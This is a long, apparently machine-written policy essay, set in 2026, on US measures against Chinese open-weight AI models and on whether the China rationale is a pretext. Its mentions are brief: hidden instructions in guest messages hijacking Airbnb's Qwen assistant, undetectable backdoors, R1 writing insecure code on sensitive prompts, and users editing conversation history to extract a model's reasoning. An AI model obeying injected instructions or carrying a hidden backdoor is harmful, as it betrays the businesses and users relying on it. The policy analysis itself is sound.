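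The list therefore fits complaints about copying and relative power better than complaints about compromised software. Diplomacy limits its use even for the complaints it fits. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a panel of government agencies had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Commerce has also suspended a rule that would extend the controls to affiliates of listed companies until January 10, 2027.

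Export law is also hard to use when the concern is that American open weights help China. According to the Harvard Law Review, the regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed, and weights that anyone can download probably qualify. The government therefore has a stronger legal case for controlling models whose weights are private than models whose weights are published.

Even Commerce's claim of authority over closed models is uncertain. Its June order treated access to Anthropic's closed models as an export, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called novel. A customer who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, and according to Harvard Law Review, the export bureau had earlier said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

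The government would have to act before publication to keep American open weights from China. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argued in 2025 that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open release. Thieves and middlemen could still pass the files to China, and the controls would not affect criminals in the United States. The controls might also reduce American influence. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that users abroad would turn to Chinese models, which already accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over one year.

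### Supply-chain and emergency powers

The Commerce Department has another power that suits the inbound argument better, because it is meant to control foreign technology entering the United States. Under its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme, the department could forbid American companies to host Chinese models or send traffic to Chinese APIs. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives two precedents.

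In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It reasoned that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, and that its software had privileged access to customers' computers. Commerce did not need to show that the software worked badly. Its January 2025 rule on connected vehicles was broader, defining a category of technology and banning it if the supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Officials could follow the Kaspersky approach and ban one developer's models, or follow the vehicle approach and use test results to define which models and uses to restrict.

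The Kaspersky precedent supports restricting models over possible backdoors, since no test can rule them out. But antivirus software receives frequent updates, so its maker can change what it does on a customer's machine. A company running downloaded weights receives nothing new from Moonshot unless it chooses to install another version. DeepSeek's app and API are more like Kaspersky's products than DeepSeek's weights are.

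The ICTS programme relies on a national emergency declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that is also the legal basis for many sanctions. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

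It is unsettled whether the limit protects model weights. Weights are a file of numbers that people publish and copy, much like a dataset, but they also run as part of a program that carries out tasks. Harvard Law Review reports that a company challenging the June order has argued that Anthropic's models are informational materials. That argument would be at least as strong for weights that anyone can download.

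Sanctions are also difficult to apply because many users have no dealings with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese model developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Blocking payments to Alibaba would not affect Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen. But IEEPA also covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the government might argue that it covers every copy of a model because the developer holds the copyright. Under that argument, sanctioning a developer would also ban the use of models it has already published.

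Congress could pass a law that avoids the limits in IEEPA, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. American law usually guards against prior censorship by requiring clear standards, quick decisions and prompt court review. The First Amendment objection is strongest against a rule that requires developers to get permission to publish. It is much weaker against rules on what federal agencies buy, because those rules don't stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model.

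### Whom a ban on business use would reach

Amodei argues that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open weights would restrict the wrong people. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that people who misuse models "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also considers American companies' use of a model irrelevant to Chinese power, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military and security services.

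The difficulty of enforcement supports his argument about misuse. Tom's Hardware notes that copies of open weights exist on many sites and file-sharing networks. A company can run a copy in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators cannot easily see which model it uses, or alter it until nobody can tell which parts came from the Chinese model and which from an American one. If regulators would struggle to find an established company using the model, they would have little hope of finding a criminal abroad.

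Amodei's argument leaves out unskilled criminals who may have to rent access to Kimi K3 from a hosting company, because its 2.8 trillion parameters are far too many for an ordinary computer. If American hosts had to drop the model, these criminals would lose some convenient suppliers. But hosts in other countries could take their place, and American hosts can at least watch for suspicious requests and respond to subpoenas. A ban would also have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate its own break-in.

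Supporters of a ban can reply that Amodei considers only two dangers, and that two others, compromise and dependence, mainly harm the business that uses the model. A rule that only law-abiding businesses obey would still protect those businesses. This reply is partly right, because a bank that stops using an easily hijacked model can no longer be attacked through it, but the bank gains little if its next model is just as easy to hijack.

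The benefit of using a ban to reduce dependence on Chinese models is less clear. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run. A ban would make companies pay for replacements immediately to avoid the possibility of having to pay for them later.

Many businesses would also go from depending on Chinese models to depending on closed ones, because the House committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports the industry's warning that broad controls could leave businesses more reliant on closed providers. According to Tom's Hardware, a million tokens of output cost $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $50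 from Anthropic's Fable 5, about 57 times as much. Few businesses would switch to Fable 5 when cheaper American models exist, but the price gap shows why sellers of closed models would gain from a ban.

#### Does running a model on isolated machines remove the danger?

Opponents of a ban object that a company faces little danger if it runs a model on its own isolated machines. A model on a machine with no outside connection cannot send documents to anyone, whatever its developer intended. Even the House committees accept part of this objection. According to IANS, they concluded that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the model in the United States.

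But many companies that host models in America do not isolate them. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on American servers, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Any guest or host could hide instructions in a message. Hosting the models in America does not prevent such an attack, though Airbnb can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can do.

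Flaws in code written by a model can also spread beyond an isolated machine if a programmer installs the code elsewhere. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites research in which the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write severely insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20 programs in 100 normally had such flaws, up to 30 would have them after those prompts. This does not show that DeepSeek planted the behaviour, but isolating the model would not remove it.

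The objection is therefore a sound argument against a general ban, but not against all rules. A company that uses an isolated model to sort its own invoices faces almost none of the alleged danger. The risk depends on what input a model receives, what it can do and where its output goes, so a rule for particular uses would fit the risk better than a rule for all businesses.

### Rules for sensitive users and for hosts

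Government purchasing bans are the simplest rules of this kind. Agencies hold sensitive data, attract foreign spies, and can afford to pay more for a supplier they trust. An article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, opposes a general ban but accepts that the government has wide freedom not to buy particular AI products. Purchasing bans fit the argument about compromise well. They also keep agencies from becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers, but have little effect on the rest of the economy.

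It is hard to decide how far the restrictions should extend. The China FIREWALL Act closes an obvious loophole by also covering software built on restricted models, but Zhou expects this could make companies that sell to the government or work in regulated industries avoid Chinese models in general. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also raises a concern about ordinary commercial use, because code that someone writes for a startup may later reach a defence contractor. Requiring the contractor to check all the code it uses would address that concern more directly, and would also catch bad code from American models.

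Rules for critical infrastructure would extend the same protection to some private companies. Suppose a delivery company and a power grid operator each depend on a model that takes six months to replace. A serious flaw in the delivery company's model might delay deliveries, while one in the grid operator's model could endanger hospitals. A rule could require operators to show that a model resists hijacking and that they can replace it quickly. Where even a small chance of a backdoor is unacceptable, the rule could also exclude developers under an adversary's control. This fits the concerns about compromise and dependence better than a general ban, because it puts the burden of switching models where a failure would do the most harm.

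Making hosts liable for breaches, as the White House considered doing in 2025, would reach more businesses. Hosts have done little testing so far. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* finds that Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed it specifically tested a Chinese model, and Microsoft now tells customers in its documentation that it has not evaluated such models. If hosts were liable, they would have a reason to test the models, and customers could hold them responsible for breaches.

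But the 2025 draft order also required hosts to guarantee a model's security, and nobody can be sure that a model has no backdoor. Cautious hosts would withdraw every Chinese model, so the order would come close to a ban. The order would not affect companies that run the weights on their own machines, and it would not address the same flaws in American open models unless it covered them too.

In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were considering a milder measure, a disclosure rule for companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. Disclosure would help officials learn how dependent the economy is on Chinese models, which the House committees could not measure well. It would protect users less, because they can't judge a model's safety from its country of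 origin.

### Chip controls

Chip controls fit the argument about relative power because they affect how good China's next models can be, whether or not the developers publish them. They also help a little against misuse. Amodei points out that American law cannot require China to test its models, so slowing the models' development is one of the few ways to affect them.

The rule of November 16, 2026 closes a large gap. In 2009 the export bureau decided that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally use one in another country. The law firm Wiley explains the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to a company with its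 headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. Roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it.

Kratsios has said that Moonshot used advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand, and the new rule addresses the second route. Its weakness is that it depends on the provider knowing who the customer is, and a Chinese developer could hide its identity by renting through intermediaries. The rule also does not affect existing models, so it cannot protect a company from a flaw in Kimi K3.

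### Action against distillation

Measures against distillation fit the complaint about copying if they target the people doing the copying. Huizenga's bill would have the government consider punishing offenders through the Entity List and emergency economic powers, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The Atlantic Council article suggests enforcing existing laws against credential fraud and trade secret theft, because distillation itself is often legal.

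All of these need proof. *Regulate, Don't Ban* notes that Moonshot denies distilling other companies' models to build Kimi K3, and that Nathan Lambert argued Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped. The article says a wronged company should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude products that infringe American patents, copyrights or trade secrets. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical goods, not files sent electronically, so an exclusion order may not stop downloads.

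A ban on using copied models would be a weak punishment, because a developer loses little when users who pay nothing leave. The developer would lose more if licences like Kimi K3's began to bring in revenue from large American hosts. But the ban would take effect after the copying was complete, and the developer would keep whatever ability it had gained.

American companies can make copying harder without any new law. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract a model's reasoning, that it had begun to detect bulk requests, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that these steps cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic warned that copying would move to less protected services unless other providers did the same, and acknowledged that its defences could disrupt legitimate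 users.

### Mandatory testing

Of these policies, only a test for dangerous abilities measures the danger behind the misuse argument. It can be applied equally to American and Chinese models without restricting harmless ones. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should not be exempt from efforts to reduce risk.

The American government can require a test before an American developer publishes a model, and it can require the developer to keep dangerous weights private. It can only withhold access to the American market from a Chinese developer. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes this, and notes that China already requires approval from its internet regulator before anyone offers a model to the Chinese public. But if GLM-5.3 failed an American test, its weights would still be on servers around the world. American businesses would have to stop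 using it, while attackers could continue. Amodei's objection to a ban therefore applies here too, which is why he wants testing to be global.

Restricting models that fail a test would do more against compromise, since officials could also measure how easily attackers hijack a model and keep unsafe ones out of businesses that obey the law. Testers would still miss a well-hidden backdoor. Test results can also come out too late. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by someone who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but the results stayed inside the government for months. By then companies had adopted the model.

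Testing can also protect incumbents if they control it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. If closed-model companies dominated such a body, they would help decide whether their open competitors could release their models. Public criteria and outside testers would reduce that risk.

### How well each instrument fits

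In the table, "good" means a measure would directly reduce the danger, "partial" means it would help indirectly or only in some cases, and "poor" means it would have little or no effect. The last column marks measures whose most certain effect would be to protect American sellers from competition, whatever their supporters intend.

| Instrument | Misuse | Compromise | Dependence | Copying | Relative power | Mainly shields American sellers? |
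|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing ban | Poor | Good, for agencies | Partial | Poor | Poor | No |
| Critical infrastructure rules | Poor | Good, for operators | Good, for operators | Poor | Poor | No |
| Supply-chain order | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor | Yes, if it covers ordinary business use |
| Entity List designation | Poor | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | No |
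| Liability for hosts | Poor | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Yes, if it covers only Chinese models and demands a guarantee |
| General ban on business use | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor | Yes |
| Chip controls | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | No |
| Action against distillation | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good, if officials can prove it | Partial | No, unless the penalty is a ban on use |
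| Mandatory testing before release | Good for American developers, poor for foreign ones | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | No, if the same test applies to all |

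## Is the China argument a pretext or a second reason?

Most of the people who have spoken publicly seem to be offering China as a second reason for restriction, not as a pretext. The suspicion of pretext is strongest for the measures that officials discussed in July 2026, because they had considered similar measures a year earlier and because copying, the complaint they stressed, did not explain how broad the measures were. Even if the second reason is sincere, it is a problem for conditional openness, because a model can pass every test for misuse and still be banned.

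### What makes a reason a pretext?

A pretext is a reason that someone gives for a demand but that isn't why they make it, and they would make the same demand without it. Suppose a senator wants to ban a Chinese model because, the senator says, terrorists could use it, and tests then show that it would not help them. A senator who was worried about terrorists will stop calling for the ban, while one who used terrorism as a pretext will look for another reason to support it.

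This check can mislead when someone has two good reasons. Suppose another senator worries about both terrorists and dependence on China, and would vote for the ban for either reason alone. The tests remove the worry about terrorists, but the senator still votes for the ban. Terrorism was not a pretext, because the senator would have acted on it alone. So a stated reason is a pretext only if the speaker would make the demand without it and would not make the demand for that reason alone.

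Whether a reason is a pretext depends on the speaker's motives, not on the quality of the argument. A company that only wants to get rid of a competitor may still be right that the competitor's model is easy to hijack, so its motives and its argument have to be judged separately.

A change in the stated reason for restrictions can look like a pretext when it isn't one. People can add a reason and keep the old one, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it began to warn about Chinese state control. They can also change their minds because the facts have changed. And a coalition's public argument can change because a different member is speaking for it, even if no member has changed their own argument.

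### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle named such coalitions after the supporters of laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because their legal competitors had to close. Officials were content because the laws were easy to administer.

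Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He expected industry to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that companies often want rules that protect them from competition, and that a carefully drafted rule can do this while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

The pattern could fit restrictions on Chinese AI, with people who fear Beijing as the Baptists and sellers of closed models as the bootleggers. A rule based on a model's country of origin would also suit officials, because looking up a company's headquarters is much easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

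But the Baptists did object to drinking. The bootleggers' profits did not show whether the Baptists were sincere or whether closing bars reduced drinking. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary proves little. Yandle later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

The suspicion that safety arguments serve commercial interests is older than the argument about Chinese models. Opponents of AI regulation were voicing it long before DeepSeek released R1. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) published an essay with a section on "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The Baptists were the people spreading what he considered a moral panic, and the bootleggers were those who took advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

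A 2018 George Washington University working paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists*, adds that the kind of Baptist argument that wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. This suggests how stated criteria could be replaced even if nobody lies. Under one president, a company that wants less competition from open models might support researchers who fear biological weapons, and under the next it might support officials who fear China. Both groups would mean what they say, and the company's own reason for wanting restrictions would not have changed. To show that this has happened, a critic would need evidence that the same company backed both groups for the same purpose.

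### How the Supreme Court judged stated reasons

American judges have faced the same problem with government decisions. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship on the census. The Secretary of Commerce said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The Court found the decision reasonable on the evidence, then examined how the Secretary had reached it. He had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and the Court found no hint that he was considering the Voting Rights Act at the time. His policy director didn't know why he wanted the question but saw it as part of the job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data. When that failed, the Secretary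 contacted the attorney general, and the Justice Department sent a request that drew heavily on material from Commerce staff. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data it had said it needed.

The Court concluded that the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. It did not rule that the government could never ask the question.

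This is a hard standard for critics to meet. The Court thought it normal for officials to arrive with a policy in mind, look for support and have lawyers work out a legal basis. Judges also may not reject a stated reason just because officials might have had other, unstated ones. In the census case, officials gave only one reason, and the judges had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which showed that this reason had played an insignificant part. Outsiders have no comparable record of the deliberations about Chinese models.

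In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government gave two reasons for a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. China could collect personal data about 170 million American users, and it could secretly alter what they saw. TikTok argued that the second reason was an attempt to control speech, and that Congress would not have passed the law for the first reason alone.

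The justices left open how courts should judge laws with mixed reasons. They applied the test TikTok had proposed and found enough evidence that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. A House report had focused on data, no legislator appeared to dispute the risk, and the House had voted 352 to 65 for the measure. The Court thus checked the second half of the definition of pretext, whether the stated reason would have been enough by itself.

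TikTok also objected that the law spared other apps that could collect just as much data. The Court agreed that singling out one business without a persuasive reason can raise doubts about the government's real purpose, as it had in an earlier case about video games. But it considered TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control good reasons for singling it out, and it allowed the government to address one part of a problem first.

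Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, says the arguments against Chinese AI are nearly identical to those against TikTok. The Supreme Court's reasoning in the TikTok case applies less well to Chinese AI. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow and that a law aimed at anyone else would need a separate inquiry. The concern about data could support a rule against DeepSeek's app but would hardly support one against weights that a company runs on its own servers. The Court also deferred to Congress's predictions about China, but someone trying to find out what officials really believed has no reason to defer to them.

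### Five tests

The definition and the two cases suggest five things to check:

- Same speaker: a pretext belongs to a particular person or organisation, so the comparison has to be between its own earlier and later statements. If different people make the two arguments, nobody has swapped one reason for another.
- Timing: the demand may be older than the reason, as it was with the census question. This is suspicious if nothing happened in between that would justify the new reason.
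- Fit: when a measure would do little about the stated danger, its supporters may want it for something else. They may also have misjudged what it would do.
- Equal treatment of like cases: people who cite a danger should want the same rule wherever that danger is equally great. TikTok's lawyers relied on this test and lost, because the Court saw a relevant difference between TikTok and other apps.
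- Lapse: the most direct evidence comes when a reason disappears and the demand either disappears too or carries on. If it carries on, a second sincere reason may be the cause.

### Four models

Checking whether a restriction treats models equally can distinguish between the possible reasons for it. Suppose developers are about to publish four open-weight models, two American and two Chinese. One from each country is weak, perhaps a small translation model, and the other can build working cyberattacks.

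| Model | Capability-based rule | Origin-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weak American | Free | Free |
| Dangerous American | Restricted | Free |
| Weak Chinese | Free | Restricted |
| Dangerous Chinese | Restricted | Restricted |

A rule based on misuse and a rule based on origin would both restrict a dangerous Chinese model and leave a weak American one alone. They differ on a dangerous American model, which only the misuse rule would restrict, and a weak Chinese one, which only the origin rule would restrict. We can therefore tell which rule a person holds by asking about those two models. Someone who cites misuse but would restrict only the Chinese models is applying the origin rule.

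That still leaves the motive for the origin-based rule unknown. An official who fears backdoors and a company that fears cheap competition would both restrict the weak Chinese model and release the dangerous American one. Other cases would tell them apart:

- A strong, free model from France would compete with American sellers but would not give Beijing any control. The official would welcome it, and the company would not.
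- A publicly funded American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China but take customers from closed American models. The official would again be in favour.
- A Chinese model in a field where no American company sells anything would threaten nobody's sales. The official would worry about it as much as before.
- A rule limited to power grids and defence contractors would deal with much of the security danger while leaving most of the market open. The official might accept it, but it would do little for the company.

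The House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended building an American open alternative, which would hurt the sellers of closed models. This is evidence against the idea that the committees were working for OpenAI and Anthropic, though they may still have wanted to help American industry as a whole.

The most useful test of officials' reasons would be an American open-weight model as cyber-capable as the best Chinese one. Officials who cite misuse should want to restrict such a model, while those who cite only China should have no reason to. No such model has been released yet, and in September 2026 CAISI described the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Lambert has urged American companies to publish one of similar ability, because he expects this to shift attention from Chinese copying to the risks of frontier models in general.

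### The case that China is a pretext

The advocates' charge of pretext depends on four claims: some people have wanted to restrict open weights all along, their stated reasons have changed, new evidence doesn't explain the changes, and they profit from restriction whatever the reason. If all four are true, meeting the current criterion will only lead these people to set another.

There is some evidence that the demand has persisted. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source opposed the bans and did not say which reasons the laboratories gave, so each approach may have followed a new event. Uren also reported the claim but took it from Axios, so the second report isn't independent evidence.

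The public argument clearly changed. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the latest fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. Some supporters of open models, though, see a single demand throughout. Willison read the July industry letter as a response to limits based on "safety", although the officials it was meant to influence were mainly talking about China.

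The Atlantic Council article describes a longer pattern in which officials identify a misuse, treat the technology itself as the threat and seek a ban. It cites the disputes over strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021. Both support the claim that governments overreact to new technology, but since neither ended in an outright ban, they aren't evidence that a ban will come eventually.

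The claim that new evidence doesn't explain the changes is the weakest of the four. Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese developers overtook American ones in open weights, American companies adopted their models, and Beijing drafted controls on the export of AI. Any of these developments could give someone a sincere new reason to support restrictions. The evidence of misuse also grew stronger, so supporters of restrictions didn't need the China argument to replace a failed one. Lambert himself wrote in July that the main force behind regulation was the prospect of an open model as capable as Mythos, which is the original misuse argument.

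David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture points to a real commercial interest, but the other side has commercial interests too. An executive at Replit, a coding company that signed the July letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on what companies pay for AI. According to the Atlantic Council article, Microsoft's chief executive said in 2000 that the free operating system Linux had "the characteristics of communism". In 2026 Microsoft sold access to open models and organised the letter defending them. Because both sides have a financial interest, that interest alone can't prove that either side's argument is a pretext.

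#### A ban by other means

Some critics say that Anthropic can get the effect of a ban without asking for one. Masnick complains that the company opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban everything that makes them good. Just Security predicts that officials following Anthropic's policy would approve open models from companies such as Mistral and Nvidia and use unproven allegations of distillation to exclude Chinese ones. Lambert adds that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve, so cutting off future versions would gradually destroy the products.

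These critics are probably right that the measures would slow Chinese open models, but Amodei is open about wanting that. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, and that the backing of an authoritarian state mattered far more than whether the developers released their weights. He may be wrong, or may have a further motive, but he is not hiding the purpose of the measures.

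### The case for a separate argument

Supporters of the China argument can point out that it has its own premises: Beijing's power over Chinese companies, the difficulty of finding backdoors and the cost of replacing a supplier. None of these depends on whether a terrorist could use the model. Even if tests proved that every open-weight model was useless to criminals, a defence contractor would have as much reason to worry about who trained the one it used.

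The China argument also leads to different rules. People who worried only about open weights would have no reason to restrict the DeepSeek app or remote access to American chips, yet officials have restricted both. The argument does not apply to American open models, so its supporters can back those models without contradicting themselves, as the Trump administration has.

The China argument is also older than the dispute over AI models. The House passed its TikTok bill in March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released R1. Nobody was proposing to restrict open weights when lawmakers began to worry about Huawei's telephone equipment. Masnick treats the resemblance between these campaigns as a sign that the new one is equally bad. But if the same politicians had long distrusted Chinese technology in general, they did not invent this argument to save a failing campaign against open weights.

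Uren notes that the Chinese government was also considering limits on open models, and suspects that it will not tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. Because the Chinese government has no wish to protect Anthropic's profits, its interest in limits suggests that American companies did not simply invent the danger of misuse. But that interest does not support the separate claim that Chinese models are dangerous because they are Chinese.

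These points show that a separate argument exists and that a reasonable person could hold it, but not that everyone who uses it is sincere. In the census case, the Court found the decision reasonable but the official explanation for it contrived.

### What the tests find

Few of the people in the dispute replaced the misuse argument with the China argument. OpenAI kept the first when it added the second, and Anthropic has made both since at least early 2025. Senator Josh Hawley followed his bill against all Chinese AI with one that would have required federal evaluation of advanced models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He probably would not have done so if China were a pretext for protecting those companies. The officials who led the response to Kimi K3 served in an administration that had begun by revoking Biden's order on dangerous models, so they are also unlikely to have adopted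 the China argument as a substitute for misuse.

The advocates' best evidence is the timing. Officials drafted measures against Chinese models in 2025, a year before the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. That accusation cannot have been the original reason for the measures, because neither Fable 5 nor Kimi K3 existed in 2025. This resembles the census case, in which the Secretary knew what he wanted before he had a reason to give.

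But the officials may have had a security reason in 2025 and found another in 2026. They may also have been worried about copying in general since the first accusations against DeepSeek. The Supreme Court would not have called their earlier preference improper. Without internal documents, there is no way to tell whether copying was the deciding reason or the most convenient one.

The complaint about copying was also a poor fit for the measures under discussion in 2026, which would reportedly have applied to Chinese makers of open models as a group. Uren was not convinced that distillation was "the whole ballgame". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was no defender of Chinese open models, and the Atlantic Council article reports that he had warned of "full AI communism". But even he doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. If copying was only part of the problem,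 some of the people who wanted action must have had another reason, which could have been national security, commercial advantage or both.

The officials do better on equal treatment. The harshest action they took when citing misuse was the June order against Anthropic, which targeted closed American models. According to the July letter that Microsoft (2026) published, closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Anyone who cites misuse should therefore want closed models tested too, as Amodei does. He also wrote that the risk of misuse was the same wherever an open model came from.

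The Next Web also tested Anthropic's consistency, observing that a sentence from the company's objection to its own shutdown in June would describe the case against banning Chinese models if three words were changed. Amodei has rejected such a ban, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic is inconsistent. It is less clear how Anthropic would treat an American startup that distilled its models. Whether it wanted the same penalties for that startup as for a Chinese company would show whether its concern is copying or China. Amodei's statement implies that it is China.

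There is little evidence yet on whether demands for restrictions lapse when the reason given for them doesn't hold up. Biden's officials declined to restrict open weights in 2024 for lack of evidence, which suggests their concern about misuse was sincere. The Trump administration's retreat in the summer of 2026 is not evidence either way about its sincerity, because nobody had shown by then that the security concerns were mistaken.

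Two claims can still be checked. Lambert warned on July 12 that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open models above roughly the level of GLM-5.2 within six months. By early December, five months later, no such rule existed, although GLM-5.3 was well above that level. Amodei wrote that testing should decide whether open models are riskier than closed ones. If a strong Chinese model passes, and Anthropic then opposes its use by American businesses on other grounds, the advocates will have much better evidence than they have now.

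The last test is harder to apply to laws. Yandle argued that an existing regulation results from a political bargain that was hard to reach, so the groups that gained from it will resist repeal. A ban could therefore outlast the reason for it even if everyone who voted for it was sincere.

### What a second reason does to conditional openness

Under conditional openness, developers accept tests and may release the weights of models that pass. This worked in principle in 2024 because misuse was the main reason for restriction. Once officials add competition with China as a reason, a model that passes can still be restricted, because that reason doesn't depend on test results. This is true even if every official is honest, and it is the strongest remaining objection from advocates of open weights.

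A second ground can reduce a developer's reason to make its model safe. Let *V* be the value of access to the American market, *C* the cost of the safety work needed to pass the tests, and *p* the chance that the government will exclude the model anyway. The work pays for itself only if

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *C*

Suppose access to the American market is worth $15 million to a developer and the required safety work costs $10 million. With no second ground for exclusion, the developer gains $5 million by doing the work. If there is an even chance of exclusion anyway, access is worth only $7.5 million on average and the developer loses money. In this example, the incentive disappears once *p*, the chance of being excluded despite doing the work, exceeds one third. Under a strict origin-based rule, *p* is 1 for every Chinese developer, so none of them can gain American access by doing safety work.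 Some would still do it for other customers or their own government, but the United States would have given up one of its few ways of influencing them.

The effect on Americans depends on whether they publish their own models or use Chinese ones. A developer in California that passes the tests can still publish its own model, because the argument about dependence and backdoors doesn't apply to it, though the older worry that American weights help China could still cause it trouble. The shift has created much more uncertainty for a company that uses Chinese weights. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator in which nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their production work on open-weight models.

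Governments elsewhere face the same uncertainty. Woodward and Rogoyski regard open weights as a hedge for countries that might lose access to closed American models, as many did in June 2026. But if Washington also regulates which open models its companies and allies may use, access to both kinds of model depends on the same government. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to assume that a change in policy could affect the availability of any open model, and to keep lawful copies of the weights and the hardware to run them. The hardware is a serious obstacle, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

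If many users follow that advice, restrictions based on misuse will also become less effective. People who trust the bargain can wait for test results before they adopt a model, but those who expect a ban unrelated to the results will download it on the day of release, before testing is finished, and keep a copy.

Distrust also makes compromise harder. Lambert wants the open community to "hold the line" and concede nothing on distillation, because he thinks the proposed remedies would amount to a ban. His position makes sense if officials will use any new power for any purpose. But refusing all rules also hurts the open side. Without an agreed test, an open developer can't prove that a model is safe, and officials alarmed by one dangerous model may restrict harmless ones too.

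In their July letter, the startups offer a more promising answer. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the startups accept stricter requirements in government and critical infrastructure for models that are developed, controlled or remotely operated by a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. They reject such requirements for publicly available weights run in the United States, unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues. The security argument would then apply only to those cases, and any other model that passed the misuse tests would be unrestricted. Such a promise would be more credible in a statute than in a company's blog post, because Congress can bind the agencies that would otherwise add new grounds for restriction.

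### Do safety advocates answer for arguments about China?

Many researchers who support restricting models to prevent misuse have never asked for restrictions based on country of origin. Özcan and colleagues want release decisions to depend on demonstrated safety rather than on "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its risks, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more capable models need more regulation and models behind the frontier need less. On that view, an American company whose model is no better than the Chinese ones should be largely free to do as it likes.

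It would be unfair to hold these people responsible for what officials say about Huawei. Supporters of open-weight models would not accept being judged by the same standard. The non-profit EleutherAI signed the July letter alongside Nvidia, but nobody assumes its researchers are defending chip sales.

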